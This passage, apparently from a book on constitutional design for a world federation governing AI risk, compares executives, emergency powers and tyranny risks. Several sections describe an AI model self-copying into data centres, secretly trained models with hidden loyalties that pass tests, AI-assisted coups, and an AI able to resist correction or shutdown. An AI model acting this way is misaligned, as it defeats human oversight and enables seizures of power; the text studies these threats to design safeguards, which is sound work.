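A parliament can replace a failing leader without proving wrongdoing, whereas a president who has lost the legislature's support can stay in office until a fixed term ends. On 8 May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, the British government's majority fell from more than 200 to 81 in a vote on its conduct of the war. Neville Chamberlain resigned two days later, and Winston Churchill replaced him that same day, as Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands.

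A coalition or council can also include people from several regions, so no continent has to be shut out of the executive, as Linz feared would happen under a president. Governments deciding whether to join may care more about this than about any gain in efficiency. Parliamentary democracies have also lasted longer than presidential ones, but Cheibub showed that much of the difference probably has other causes.

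Sharing power also makes the executive harder to corrupt. Suppose each person who might hold office has an independent 10% chance of being under the control of a criminal group, a foreign government or an AI system. Bribery, blackmail and deception all count as control. The table shows how often the people under control could force a decision through, and how often they could block one that everyone else wanted.

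| Who holds power | Chance they can force a decision | Chance they can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One president | 10% | 10% |
| Five members, three votes needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five members, four votes needed | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five members, each with a veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A council that decides by simple majority is much less prone than a president to both misuse of power and paralysis. Giving every member a veto makes the council's power almost impossible to misuse, but it also makes the council very easy to paralyse. If starting something is more dangerous than stopping it, a council might require four votes to approve a very large training run and three to halt one.

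The calculation depends on the members' independence, which AI could undermine. If all five members took advice from the same AI model, anyone who corrupted the model could mislead them all, and the council would be little safer than a president. Its members would need separate staff and advisers that did not all rely on one company's models. A cabinet gives less protection than a council of equals, because a prime minister can usually dismiss ministers who object.

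### Slow and unstable coalitions

After its June 2010 election, Belgium took 541 days to form a government. Its Dutch- and French-speaking voters choose among different parties, and the largest party won only 27 of 150 seats. The two language groups disagreed about how much power the central government should keep. A world legislature would probably have many more such divisions.

Belgium coped fairly well in the meantime. The outgoing prime minister, Yves Leterme, stayed on as caretaker, and parliament let his government pass a budget and send fighter jets to Libya. The regional governments continued to run schools. Member states of a world federation would also continue most of their work, but the federation would manage the hazards for which delay is most dangerous. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would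 fall to about a fifth in 541 days.

The constitution could set a 60-day deadline for electing a prime minister. If no candidate had won a majority by then, legislators would rank the candidates, and the winner would take office. Germany's constitution has a similar last resort, which allows a candidate to become chancellor without a majority. The resulting government might be weak, but it would have full legal authority.

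The federation would also need caretaker rules for those 60 days. In New Zealand, caretaker ministers keep departments running and put off major decisions, or consult other parties about those that cannot wait. The federation's caretakers should keep every power to inspect and halt dangerous work, but they should not propose relaxing a ban or make long-term appointments. The independent AI commission should continue to decide licence applications. Otherwise a party opposed to all new AI models could stop them by dragging out the coalition talks.

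Coalitions can also collapse soon after they form. France had more than 20 governments between 1946 and 1958. In the German parliament elected in July 1932, the Nazis and Communists held more than half the seats between them, so they could bring down any government but would never have formed one together.

West Germany adopted the constructive vote of no confidence in 1949. Parliament can dismiss the chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, and it must wait 48 hours between the motion and the vote. It has removed a chancellor this way only once, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt in 1982. In a world federation, the rule would also prevent a gap in which nobody had authority to act.

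The constructive vote cannot create a majority where none exists. Belgium had already adopted a version of it before 2010, but the rule only governs how a government is removed and does not help a new one form. It can also keep in office a prime minister who no longer has the votes to pass legislation. Germany's governing coalition broke up in November 2024, and a new government took office only in May 2025, after an early election.

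### Deadlock in councils

In its yearbook for 1946–47, the United Nations called the Security Council its "executive organ". Any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. *UN Executive Council* quotes a statement by campaign groups that Russia and China vetoed four resolutions on crimes against civilians in Syria between October 2011 and September 2014. Even a unanimous decision may achieve little. In February 2018 all the Council's members voted to demand a 30-day ceasefire in Syria, but some of them ignored it.

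A qualified majority, such as two-thirds or four votes out of five, would prevent any one member from blocking a decision. But the UN has a veto because Stalin and the US Senate would probably not have accepted the Charter without one, and the great powers may demand the same of a federation. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Future Success of United Nations Hinges* (1960), Sohn favoured enlarging the Security Council to at least 17 members and ending the veto. He thought this was impossible in practice because each permanent member can block the necessary change to the Charter.

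The chapter recounts Schwartzberg's proposal to remove the veto in stages. Blocking a decision would take two permanent members for the first five years, three for the next five, and four for the last five. A drafter who had to concede a veto to get the federation started could write such a timetable into the constitution, so that the countries holding the veto would agree in advance to lose it.

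Yugoslavia's collective presidency deadlocked as the country was breaking up. After Josip Tito died in 1980, representatives of the republics and provinces took yearly turns as its head. In May 1991 Stipe Mesić of Croatia was next in line, but he needed five of the eight votes and got four, because Serbia and its allies would not support him. For more than six weeks the country had no head of state to command the army, and in that time Slovenia and Croatia declared independence and fighting began. The deadlock did not cause the break-up, but it left the army without a civilian commander whom all sides recognised. A council with an odd number of members, whose chair rotated without a vote, would have avoided this deadlock.

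Bosnia's three-member presidency, created to end the war of the 1990s, rotates its chair every eight months. An outvoted member can declare that a decision harms a vital interest of their part of the country, and regional legislators can then block it by a two-thirds vote. This veto gives politicians a reason to describe ordinary disputes as vital ones. If a world constitution protects vital interests, it should list them, and a court should decide whether a decision affects one.

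### Switzerland's Federal Council

Switzerland has had a collegiate executive since 1848. The 246 members of its parliament elect seven councillors for four-year terms. Each councillor runs a department, and one serves as president for a year without gaining any power over the others. The seven make important decisions together, by majority if necessary, and those who lose the vote are expected to defend the result in public. Parliament cannot dismiss councillors during their term, and it has refused a new term to only four in more than 175 years.

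This council can also act quickly. In March 2023 the bank Credit Suisse was close to collapse, and its failure could have spread to banks in other countries. Within a few days the councillors used emergency powers to help arrange a takeover by its rival UBS, with large public guarantees. The lower house of parliament voted against the guarantees in April, but they were already binding. The Swiss case is therefore better evidence that a council can act quickly than that others can correct its decisions.

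The world lacks several of the conditions that help the Swiss system work. In Switzerland, four nationwide parties hold all seven executive seats and win most of the votes. Language and religion also divide the Swiss along different lines, so people who lose one argument may win the next. In a world federation, a division between rich and poor countries would repeatedly put many of the same governments on opposite sides.

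Referendums give Swiss parties a further reason to cooperate, since 50,000 signatures are enough to force a national vote on a new law. Large parties could easily collect that many, so it is safer to include them in the government than to leave them out. In a world federation, the same share of the population would be about 45 million people.

The Swiss also took decades to share power. The first councillors all came from the side that had won a short civil war in 1847. No Catholic conservative joined the council until 1891, and no socialist until 1943. A federation facing superintelligence could not wait 43 years for its opposition to get a seat, so the constitution would have to guarantee seats to different regions from the start. Guaranteed seats could not, however, create the trust that the Swiss built over those decades.

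### One alarm under three executives

In the earlier example, an AI model has copied itself into data centres serving hospitals and banks in three countries. Here the model is unlicensed, the countries are Brazil, India and Germany, and the federal AI commission reports it late on a Saturday night. Inspectors have already halted the original, but only the executive may order whole data centres offline. The commission thinks the report is probably right, but it cannot rule out that a rival company faked the evidence. The times in the table are rough guesses.

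| | President | Cabinet | Council of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president alone | The prime minister, with the ministers concerned | Any three members |
| How fast | Under 30 minutes | One to three hours | One to three hours |
| Who can stop the decision | A federal court | A court, the rest of the cabinet, or the legislature by changing the government | A court, or three members |
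| How an error is corrected | The president reverses the order, or a court does | The cabinet reverses it, or a new government does | Three members vote again, or a court reverses it |

A president can act faster than a parliamentary or collegiate executive, which matters if an AI system is copying itself every few minutes. But if the evidence for an order turns out to be fake, the president has the strongest personal reason not to admit it. A court can reverse an unlawful order but should not reverse a lawful one for being unwise, so only the president could correct such a mistake.

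In a cabinet, other ministers hear the evidence and can object before the government orders a data centre to shut down. But if the prime minister's majority depends on Brazilian members, their leader might threaten to leave the coalition unless Brazil's data centre stays online. If the government makes a serious mistake, the legislature can replace it within days, provided it can agree on a successor.

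Three members of a council can outvote a colleague who wants to protect a data centre at home. A member who voted against the order has reason to look for evidence that it was wrong, and needs only three votes, including their own, to reverse it. Under the Earth Constitution, the order would also have to go through the head of the enforcement system, because the Presidium does not command the police. If that official doubted the report, the copies could spread while the two offices argued. But the same separation would protect people from a Presidium that wanted to switch off its critics' computers.

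A council could be almost as fast as a president if one member were always on duty. Swiss law lets the president of the Federal Council decide alone in urgent cases and then requires the other members to consider the decision. In the federation, the member on duty could take the data centres offline for a few hours, and the order would lapse unless three members confirmed it. An attacker could learn from a public rota which member to deceive, so the council should draw the duty member by lot each day and keep the name secret.

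## Emergency powers and safeguards against permanent tyranny

An official who can cut off data centres in three countries with one order could use the same power against newspapers or opposition parties. National governments have often misused emergency powers in this way, and other countries have sometimes sheltered the victims or defeated the government responsible. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in 1945, after the regime had crushed almost all resistance inside Germany. The strongest objection to a world federation, or any other world state, is that if it became a tyranny, there would be no foreign army to defeat it and no other country to flee to.

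### A world with nothing outside it

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the objection in 1795. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he argues that separate states, though always close to war, are better than a single power that has absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy.

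Kant allows that a "federative union" could keep separate states from fighting, but elsewhere in the essay he makes clear that he means a league with no power to coerce its members. That is closer to a confederation than to a federation with its own inspectors. His reason for expecting a despotism to collapse is also weaker now. In 1795 an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila, and today it would take less than a second. A modern despotism that could enforce its laws everywhere might never fall into anarchy, which would make it worse than the one Kant feared.

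In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long a totalitarian regime could last. Most totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were short-lived, which he argues was partly luck. The Nazis fell because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Communist rule had been most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so bad results did not force the change. Caplan thinks later leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

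A regime can hide the comparison with better societies by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But it then misses the ideas that other countries develop, and may eventually fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

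Caplan doubts that better surveillance would prolong a totalitarian regime much, because Stalin and Mao kept control without it. He worries more about technology that would solve succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters within the ruling party or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. He wrote before modern AI, but a dictator might also train an AI system to continue the same policies after the dictator's death.

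Bryan Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He calls these figures guesswork, and they rest on a handful of regimes. By his estimates, such a government is 250 times as likely if the world unifies as it is if the number of countries never falls. On Econlib in 2008, he warned that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could make a greater one more likely.

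The objection also applies to misrule much milder than Stalin's. A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad. If a federation had only a few powers, people could still move to a member state with better schools or lower taxes, but they could not escape a bad federal rule on DNA synthesis. This is a good reason to limit the federation to a few powers.

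### Decay and competence

Robin Hanson, who doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous, also worries about world government. *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, starts from the observation that software, legal systems and firms tend to decay with age. Each change makes their parts more dependent on each other, which makes the next change harder, until replacing the whole system is easier than repairing it. Industries with many competing firms keep improving because new firms replace old ones, but nothing could replace a world government in this way. Hanson also calls world government a single point of failure, which would raise the risks of "global suicide" and of an entrenched totalitarian regime.

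He later described an almost opposite danger in *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias. He had assumed that any world government would be too clumsy to last, but thought one that used futarchy might not be. Under futarchy, which he proposed, people choose goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. A government with the goal of preserving itself while keeping its residents content might become very good at preventing rivals, even as humanity slowly dwindled. A government with superintelligent advisers could be just as competent, so a drafter should worry about the goals officials give their AI systems as well as about cruel rulers.

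Hanson thinks a world government is very likely in the long run. In *Is World Government Inevitable?*, he points to imperial China, where the belief that the known world should have a single ruler helped the empire survive long periods of military and economic failure. He infers that a world government would be hard to stop once it had started, and that people should avoid starting one before they can coordinate well enough. On Overcoming Bias, he also advises improving the machinery of government first. This is sensible if there is time. If the worst danger from AI comes within a few decades, the drafter can follow the advice only in part, for example by giving the federation one or two powers at first and keeping each separate enough to repair or abolish without disturbing the others. Hanson asks whether simple, modular institutions would decay less.

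### Tyranny without a federation

Bostrom replied to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian world government better than the present system does. He also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically but could decay later, and that nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to rule the world.

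Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford research group, take a possibility like Bostrom's seriously in *AGI and World Government*. If AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AI as capable as people could become a world government in practice, without anyone having voted for it. Whether Bostrom or Caplan is right depends largely on how long the leading project could stay ahead. Separate countries would still check each other if rivals caught up within months, but the world might already be moving towards a single ruler if the lead lasted for years and kept growing. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (Hughes, 2008) makes the general point that anarchy, like government, has risks.

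A federation would also preserve part of the outside world that Caplan considers important. Its member states would have their own elections, courts, police and newspapers, so federal leaders could still see freer and more prosperous places than their own capital. But this would help only as long as the federal government could not take over the members. India's constitution lets the central government dismiss a state's government when it judges that the state can no longer be governed lawfully. Central governments have used this power more than a hundred times, often against states run by their opponents, though less freely since the Supreme Court began reviewing their reasons in 1994. A world constitution should not include such a power at all.

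### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity has a 0.2% chance of extinction each year without a federation and a 0.05% chance with one. Suppose also that the federation brings a 0.1% chance each year of lasting tyranny, and that this is as bad as extinction. Over 100 years, the chance of extinction without a federation is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. With a federation, the chance of either catastrophe is 1 − 0.9985^100, or about 14%. On these figures, having a federation is slightly better than not having one. A yearly chance of tyranny above 0.15% would outweigh the reduction in extinction risk.

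The answer depends heavily on how bad tyranny is. The 14% is about 4.6 percentage points of extinction and 9.3 of tyranny. The table's middle column multiplies the tyranny part by a weight, for comparison with the 18% risk of extinction without a federation.

| Lasting tyranny compared with extinction | Weighted risk over 100 years with a federation | Yearly chance of tyranny at which the federation stops being worthwhile |
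|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 9% | 0.34% |
| Equally bad | 14% | 0.15% |
| Twice as bad | 23% | 0.07% |
| Five times as bad | 51% | 0.03% |

People can reasonably disagree about how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. One reason to count tyranny as less bad is that people might one day escape it, whereas extinction ends every life and every later chance of improvement. But Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

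Caplan's estimate for a world with one government, 25% over a thousand years, is about 0.03% a year if that government existed the whole time, a fifth of the break-even figure when the two catastrophes are equally bad. If the government existed for only 200 of those years, the rate would be about 0.14% a year, almost exactly the break-even figure. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, says only that the chance within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50%. These guesses are too rough to settle the question, and the reduction in extinction risk is just as uncertain. Caplan points out that officials in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored clear evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A federation that became tyrannical might therefore become worse at preventing extinction.

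The example leaves out the risk of tyranny in a world without a federation. If there were a 0.05% yearly chance that one AI project would seize power everywhere, the federation could carry a 0.2% yearly chance of tyranny and still break even. The example also leaves out the possibility that the federation's dangerous powers outlast their purpose, which counts against the federation. Suppose the danger of extinction disappears after 50 years with or without a federation, but the federation's yearly chance of tyranny stays at 0.1%. The total risk over the full century is then about 9.5% without a federation and about 11.8% with one, even though the federation lowers the risk during the first 50 years.

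### The Roman dictatorship and Article 48

When the Roman Republic faced invasion or revolt, the Senate could ask one of the two consuls to name a dictator, normally someone other than himself. The dictator had a particular task, held office for no more than six months and had no colleague who could veto his orders. Over about three centuries, dozens of men took the office and gave it up, many of them well before their six months were up.

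No one served as dictator for 120 years after 202 BC. Then Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, had himself made dictator without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The old rules had sensibly separated the person who created the emergency power from the person who used it. But they worked only while Roman armies were loyal to the Republic, and by Sulla's time soldiers depended on their generals for land and money.

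Germany's constitution of 1919 had much weaker limits. Article 48 let the president take any measures needed to restore public order, use the army and suspend seven basic rights. Parliament could cancel the measures by a simple majority, but another article let the president dissolve parliament. In July 1930, parliament voted to cancel a budget that President Hindenburg had imposed under Article 48, so he dissolved parliament the same day and then reissued the budget. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932, the government issued 66 emergency decrees, while parliament passed five laws.

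A sunset clause protects people only if the body that votes on renewal is still free to refuse. Hitler's government used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution to suspend civil liberties after the parliament building burned in February 1933. The following month, with Communist members under arrest or in hiding and armed Nazis in the hall, parliament passed an act that let the cabinet make laws alone. The act was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 there was only one legal party, and parliament renewed it without difficulty.

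### Declaring, reviewing and ending an emergency

In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew each time. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. The legislature could then extend it for two months by a simple majority. Another two months would need 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every later extension 80%. In South Africa's simpler version, an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the lower house extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60%.

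The table applies Ackerman's rule to an assembly of 800, counting absent members as votes against.

| Period of the emergency | Votes needed | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None | No vote yet |
| Next two months | 401 | 400 |
| Months three and four | 480 | 321 |
| Months five and six | 560 | 241 |
| Each later two months | 640 | 161 |

A government with a bare majority could keep its emergency powers for about nine weeks. After that it would need opposition votes, so it would have to show opponents its evidence and use its powers in ways they could accept. The government could try to avoid the higher voting thresholds by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. The constitution should therefore treat a second declaration about the same danger as a renewal, and let a court decide whether the danger is the same.

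Ackerman designed his rule for terrorist attacks, which he thought could kill huge numbers of people but could not replace the American government. He wanted frightened governments to be able to act briefly without permanently damaging liberty. The dangers a world federation exists to control may last much longer. The World Health Organization's Covid-19 emergency lasted more than three years. Under the Global Challenges Foundation's formula for 800 seats, India, China and the United States would together have about 168, enough to end any emergency after six months, even one over a disease that was still spreading. They could also end one to protect their own AI laboratories.

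If a danger lasts longer than six months, the legislature can use that time to pass an ordinary law, which courts can review in the normal way. But emergency powers can become permanent this way. The emergency France declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted nearly two years, and before it ended, parliament put several of the emergency powers into permanent law. A federation could reduce this risk by requiring any law that replaces an emergency power to expire after a few years. The powers to license and halt dangerous work would not depend on an emergency.

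Ackerman also doubted that judges could be mainly responsible for ending emergencies. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast, and Congress did not compensate those interned until 1988. Judges are as frightened as everyone else during a crisis and have less information than the government. They are better at deciding individual cases, such as whether officials have arrested the wrong person or closed a laboratory that has nothing to do with the danger. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) responded to Ackerman's proposal and criticised talk of leaving the Constitution behind in a grave crisis. A drafter can accept part of both positions by having the legislature decide how long an emergency lasts while courts continue to hear cases.

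Under one possible emergency article, three members of the federation's five-member council could declare an emergency over a hazard listed in the constitution. They would have to publish the evidence within two days unless a court agreed to keep part of it secret. The assembly would meet without waiting for the council to summon it. A majority could end the emergency at any time, and the council could not dissolve the assembly or delay its vote.

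In December 2024, South Korea showed the value of letting a legislature end emergency rule. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had got into the building, some by climbing its fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution obliged Yoon to comply, and he did before dawn. Members of a world assembly could not all reach one building in three hours, so they would need a secure way to vote remotely.

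Some rights and institutions should be protected even in an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, never allows governments to suspend the bans on torture and slavery or the freedom of thought, among other rights. A world constitution should add two more rights that can't be suspended: the right of anyone in detention to see a judge, and the right to publish criticism of the emergency. The council should have no power to remove judges, replace a member state's government or postpone an election beyond a short fixed period. No one should be able to amend the constitution until the emergency ends.

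### How governments use emergency clauses

Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *State of Emergency*, report that nine out of ten national constitutions have an emergency clause, and that half of the governments with such a clause used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), they counted at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. A drafter should therefore expect a world government to use its emergency clause and should write it with ordinary politicians in mind.

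In *Emergencies* (2022), the two economists also tested whether stronger emergency powers save lives. They compared deaths from natural disasters across countries, allowing for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. The result surprised them, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

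The finding weakens the usual argument that a government needs sweeping powers to save lives, but it does not prove that such powers cause deaths. Countries with strong emergency clauses may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials, which researchers cannot fully measure. Speed may also matter more for a runaway AI model than for a flood or earthquake, because it might be possible to switch the model off. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that presidential democracies lost fewer lives in disasters than parliamentary ones, which is modest evidence that a single leader can respond better.

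*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and found that 115, or about 13%, were unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to break the constitution than democratic ones. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Perhaps governments skip a procedure when it is too slow or too likely to go against them. If so, requiring approval from two houses, a court and most member states might lead to more illegal emergencies instead of fewer emergencies. The demanding votes should come later, as in Ackerman's plan, when the government has had time to make its case.

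Bjørnskov and Voigt found some evidence that constitutional rules constrain even military governments that took power in a coup. They also regard emergencies as especially difficult in federations. When a national government declares an emergency, it often takes over work that belongs to states or provinces. A world government would be taking over the work of whole countries, some with armies much larger than its own.

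### Belov's warning about fear

The legal scholar Martin Belov argues in *Planetary Constitutionalism* (2025) that the problem is not only badly written clauses, because overlapping crises have made emergency a normal way to govern, especially since the Covid-19 pandemic. He calls rule through fear, anger, hate and despair "dark constitutionalism". Officials in such a regime keep the forms of constitutional law but use them to control people, and they usually justify this by pointing to real and imaginary threats to life and health. Belov thinks such a regime could arise globally, and he considers it more likely than the freer world he hopes for.

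A federation founded to prevent human extinction could easily abuse emergency powers, because its leaders could describe almost any opponent as a danger to everyone's survival. If they prevented a catastrophe, nobody could be sure that it would otherwise have happened. Caplan similarly expects the risk of totalitarianism to rise whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. Hobson and Corry raise a similar concern when they object to treating every risk as a security threat.

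But Belov thinks constitutions still need fear. He describes them as records of past disasters and tools for preventing new ones. His alternative, planetary constitutionalism, which he calls a utopia, would rest on free will, mutual recognition and justice between generations, and would give some recognition to nonhuman conscious beings. A drafter can use it to decide which values to protect, but it offers little help in deciding who may close a laboratory in an emergency.

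His criticism is still useful for judging an emergency clause. After each emergency, an inquiry appointed by the opposition could publish the original warning beside what happened. If the council had declared six emergencies in ten years and four were false alarms, voters would know how far to trust the seventh. The inquiry should treat an honest false alarm as a normal result of caution. Otherwise officials would learn to defend every alarm they raised.

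### Who commands the federation's forces

A world government would need an armed force to protect its inspectors from hostile armies, but a force strong enough to defeat any country could also conquer every country. Clark and Sohn tried to avoid this dilemma by proposing to abolish national armies, so that a fairly small world force would be enough. It would have had between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time members, with no more than 3% from any one nation. At its largest, the force could have included no more than 18,000 Americans, too few to seize control of it for the United States.

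A drawback of the 3% limit is that almost all the soldiers the federation sent to Kenya would be foreigners, who would lack the reluctance soldiers often feel about shooting their own people. The plan also depends on disarmament. The United States, China and India each have more than a million people in their active forces, and none of them would disarm before it trusted the federation. So, at least in the early years, the world force would be weaker than several of the countries it had to police.

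The federation could instead borrow troops from its members. These troops are hard for a world tyrant to use because their governments can call them home, but for the same reason they may not arrive when the federation needs them. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members are supposed to agree in advance on the troops they will provide to the Security Council, but no country has made such an agreement in over 80 years.

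A mixed system seems safest while national armies still exist. A permanent federal force of perhaps 20,000 could guard inspectors and secure dangerous laboratories, but would be much too small to occupy a country. For larger operations, the federation would need contingents from at least three regions, and a government that withheld its troops could not stop the others from going. No constitution could force a nuclear-armed great power to obey, so the federation would have to put pressure on it by restricting chips, trade and membership rights.

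The constitution should also divide the authority to use force. The council could propose a large operation, but the assembly would have to approve it, and a court could forbid particular acts. Either the council or the assembly could order the troops to withdraw. The American constitution adds a financial limit by barring Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army must keep persuading Congress to pay for it. Weapons of mass destruction need stricter rules. Deudney's requirement that several parties consent separately would suit a federation that took custody of nuclear warheads before dismantling them.

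### When AI systems carry out the orders

All of these rules depend on someone refusing an illegal order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government found other commanders, so one refusal was not enough. But in South Korea in 2024, many of the soldiers at the parliament moved slowly, and their commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out.

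A president could use AI agents in place of officials who might refuse orders on grounds of conscience. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) makes the same argument about soldiers. Most would never fire on civilians, but a commander with a fully automated army would face no such resistance. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model do all 20 jobs, they will probably all make the same choice, so if the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the coup has about a 90% chance of going ahead.

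In April 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They describe three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally and use these to replace officials and soldiers. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them that behaved normally in tests and in government offices until it had a chance to act. Or a few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The report covers elected leaders who dismantle democracy from within as well as generals and company executives.

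Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on incentives and on what AI systems may soon be able to do. Armies may also automate more slowly than the report suggests, since commanders need machines that work reliably in battle. But drafters cannot wait for proof. Fisher thinks people may lack the power to repair their institutions once the automation is complete, and he advises designing them on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

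The Forethought report recommends that AI systems in government and the armed forces refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. It also recommends that independent experts examine these systems for hidden loyalties, that developers protect them against tampering, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. Fisher argues that laws will not be enough if the executive has superintelligent help and its overseers do not. He wants legislatures and courts to use AI to examine what the executive does, with people still in charge.

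Safeguards would matter most in the federation's own forces. The constitution could require a human officer to approve every use of lethal force and every arrest, and set a minimum number of human officers so that one loyal follower could not approve thousands of orders a day. Different units, like the council's advisers, could use AI models from different developers. The assembly, the courts and the member states should have AI systems as capable as the council's, paid for from a budget the council does not control.

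A model that refuses illegal orders needs a way to tell which orders are illegal. The council could define its own orders as lawful if it wrote the model's instructions. But if the model relied entirely on its own judgement, people would have handed the decision to a machine, which might refuse a lawful order to shut down a dangerous AI system. In a dispute between the council and the assembly, the model could stop and wait for a court to rule, unless waiting would endanger lives.

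Anyone who can retrain the armed forces' AI systems can quickly remove all these protections. Changing the systems' instructions should therefore require the same approvals as sending those forces into action. Engineers from several member states would check that the new version matches what the assembly approved. During an emergency, the only change allowed would be to restore an earlier approved version.

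## Preparing to share government with advanced AI

An AI system that guards a laboratory for the federation is a tool, even if its developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders. As AI systems become more capable, people may want to give some of them a larger role. A constitution could make an AI system an official adviser, let it hold an office with limited powers, give it legal rights, or let it vote. Each step would require people to know more about the system beforehand and would be harder to reverse.

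### Five roles for an AI system

Federal inspectors might use an AI model to search electricity records for hidden data centres. The model has to be accurate, and nobody outside the inspectorate should be able to control it secretly. Engineers can measure its accuracy on data centres they already know about, but secret control would be much harder to detect. If the model performed badly, the inspectors could replace it within days, as long as some of them still knew how to do the search themselves.

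An AI system serving as an official adviser would have a guaranteed part in decisions. For example, the council might have to read its assessment before relaxing any ban. The system would have to be honest, and councillors would have to be able to disagree with it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a simple case. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as the judges received warnings about its limits. The developer kept the program's method secret, and the court could not force it to disclose the method. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers.

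Judges could safely ignore COMPAS risk scores because they could assess an offender without them. Councillors might lose the ability to decide without an AI adviser if it were usually right, and the adviser would then in effect be governing. The constitution could help detect this by requiring councillors to record their own views before reading the advice, and by letting auditors publish how often councillors changed their views afterwards. The council could dismiss an adviser by a simple vote, but only if it had kept enough human analysts to do the adviser's work.

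An AI system could also hold an office with limited powers, such as deciding whether member states were complying with limits on AI training. It would have to remain reliable when governments tried to deceive it, and accept correction from people. If it reported a hidden data centre, inspectors could visit the site. A finding that a country was complying would be harder to check. If inspectors visited 300 randomly chosen sites that the system had cleared and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared sites were breaking the rules. But one illegal site among 10,000 might be enough for a catastrophe, and 300 visits would have only a 3% chance of finding it. A short fixed term would make the appointment reversible, provided human inspectors kept doing part of the job.

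*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes two possible grounds for legal rights, instrumental and inherent. Companies have rights for instrumental reasons, because it is useful for them to own property and sign contracts, while people have inherent rights because they matter in themselves. An AI system with company-like rights would need money to pay for any harm it did, and a court would need to know which copy had signed a contract, both of which auditors could check. Granting inherent rights would require knowing whether the system had experiences. No reliable test for this exists, and a model trained on human writing may claim to suffer whether or not it does.

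Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. He notes that legal systems have rarely withdrawn personhood after extending it to a new category. A more cautious step would be to give an AI system a human guardian, as New Zealand has done for the Whanganui River. The guardian could go to court to stop cruel treatment, but the system would own nothing, and the legislature could end the arrangement if researchers later showed that the system felt nothing.

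A voter needs interests and opinions of its own. If a company can change its AI systems' goals, it can control their votes. Nobody knows how to check reliably whether an AI system is independent in this sense. Giving AI systems the vote may also be impossible to reverse, because once they made up enough of the electorate, they could defeat any proposal to take it away.

### When overseers cannot judge the decisions

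Rost asks what happens to the usual checks on officials when an official is far more capable than anyone who checks it. He takes six criteria from political theory and AI safety research and considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any of them. He admits that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly.

| Criterion | What people must be able to do | Difficulty with a far more capable AI |
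|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Assess the reasons for decisions | No human may be able to follow the reasoning |
| Accountability | See what the official did, demand an explanation and impose a penalty | Overseers cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one |
| Corrigibility | Correct the official or shut it down | The AI may be able to resist |
| Non-domination | Contest decisions effectively | A legal right to object may have no practical force |
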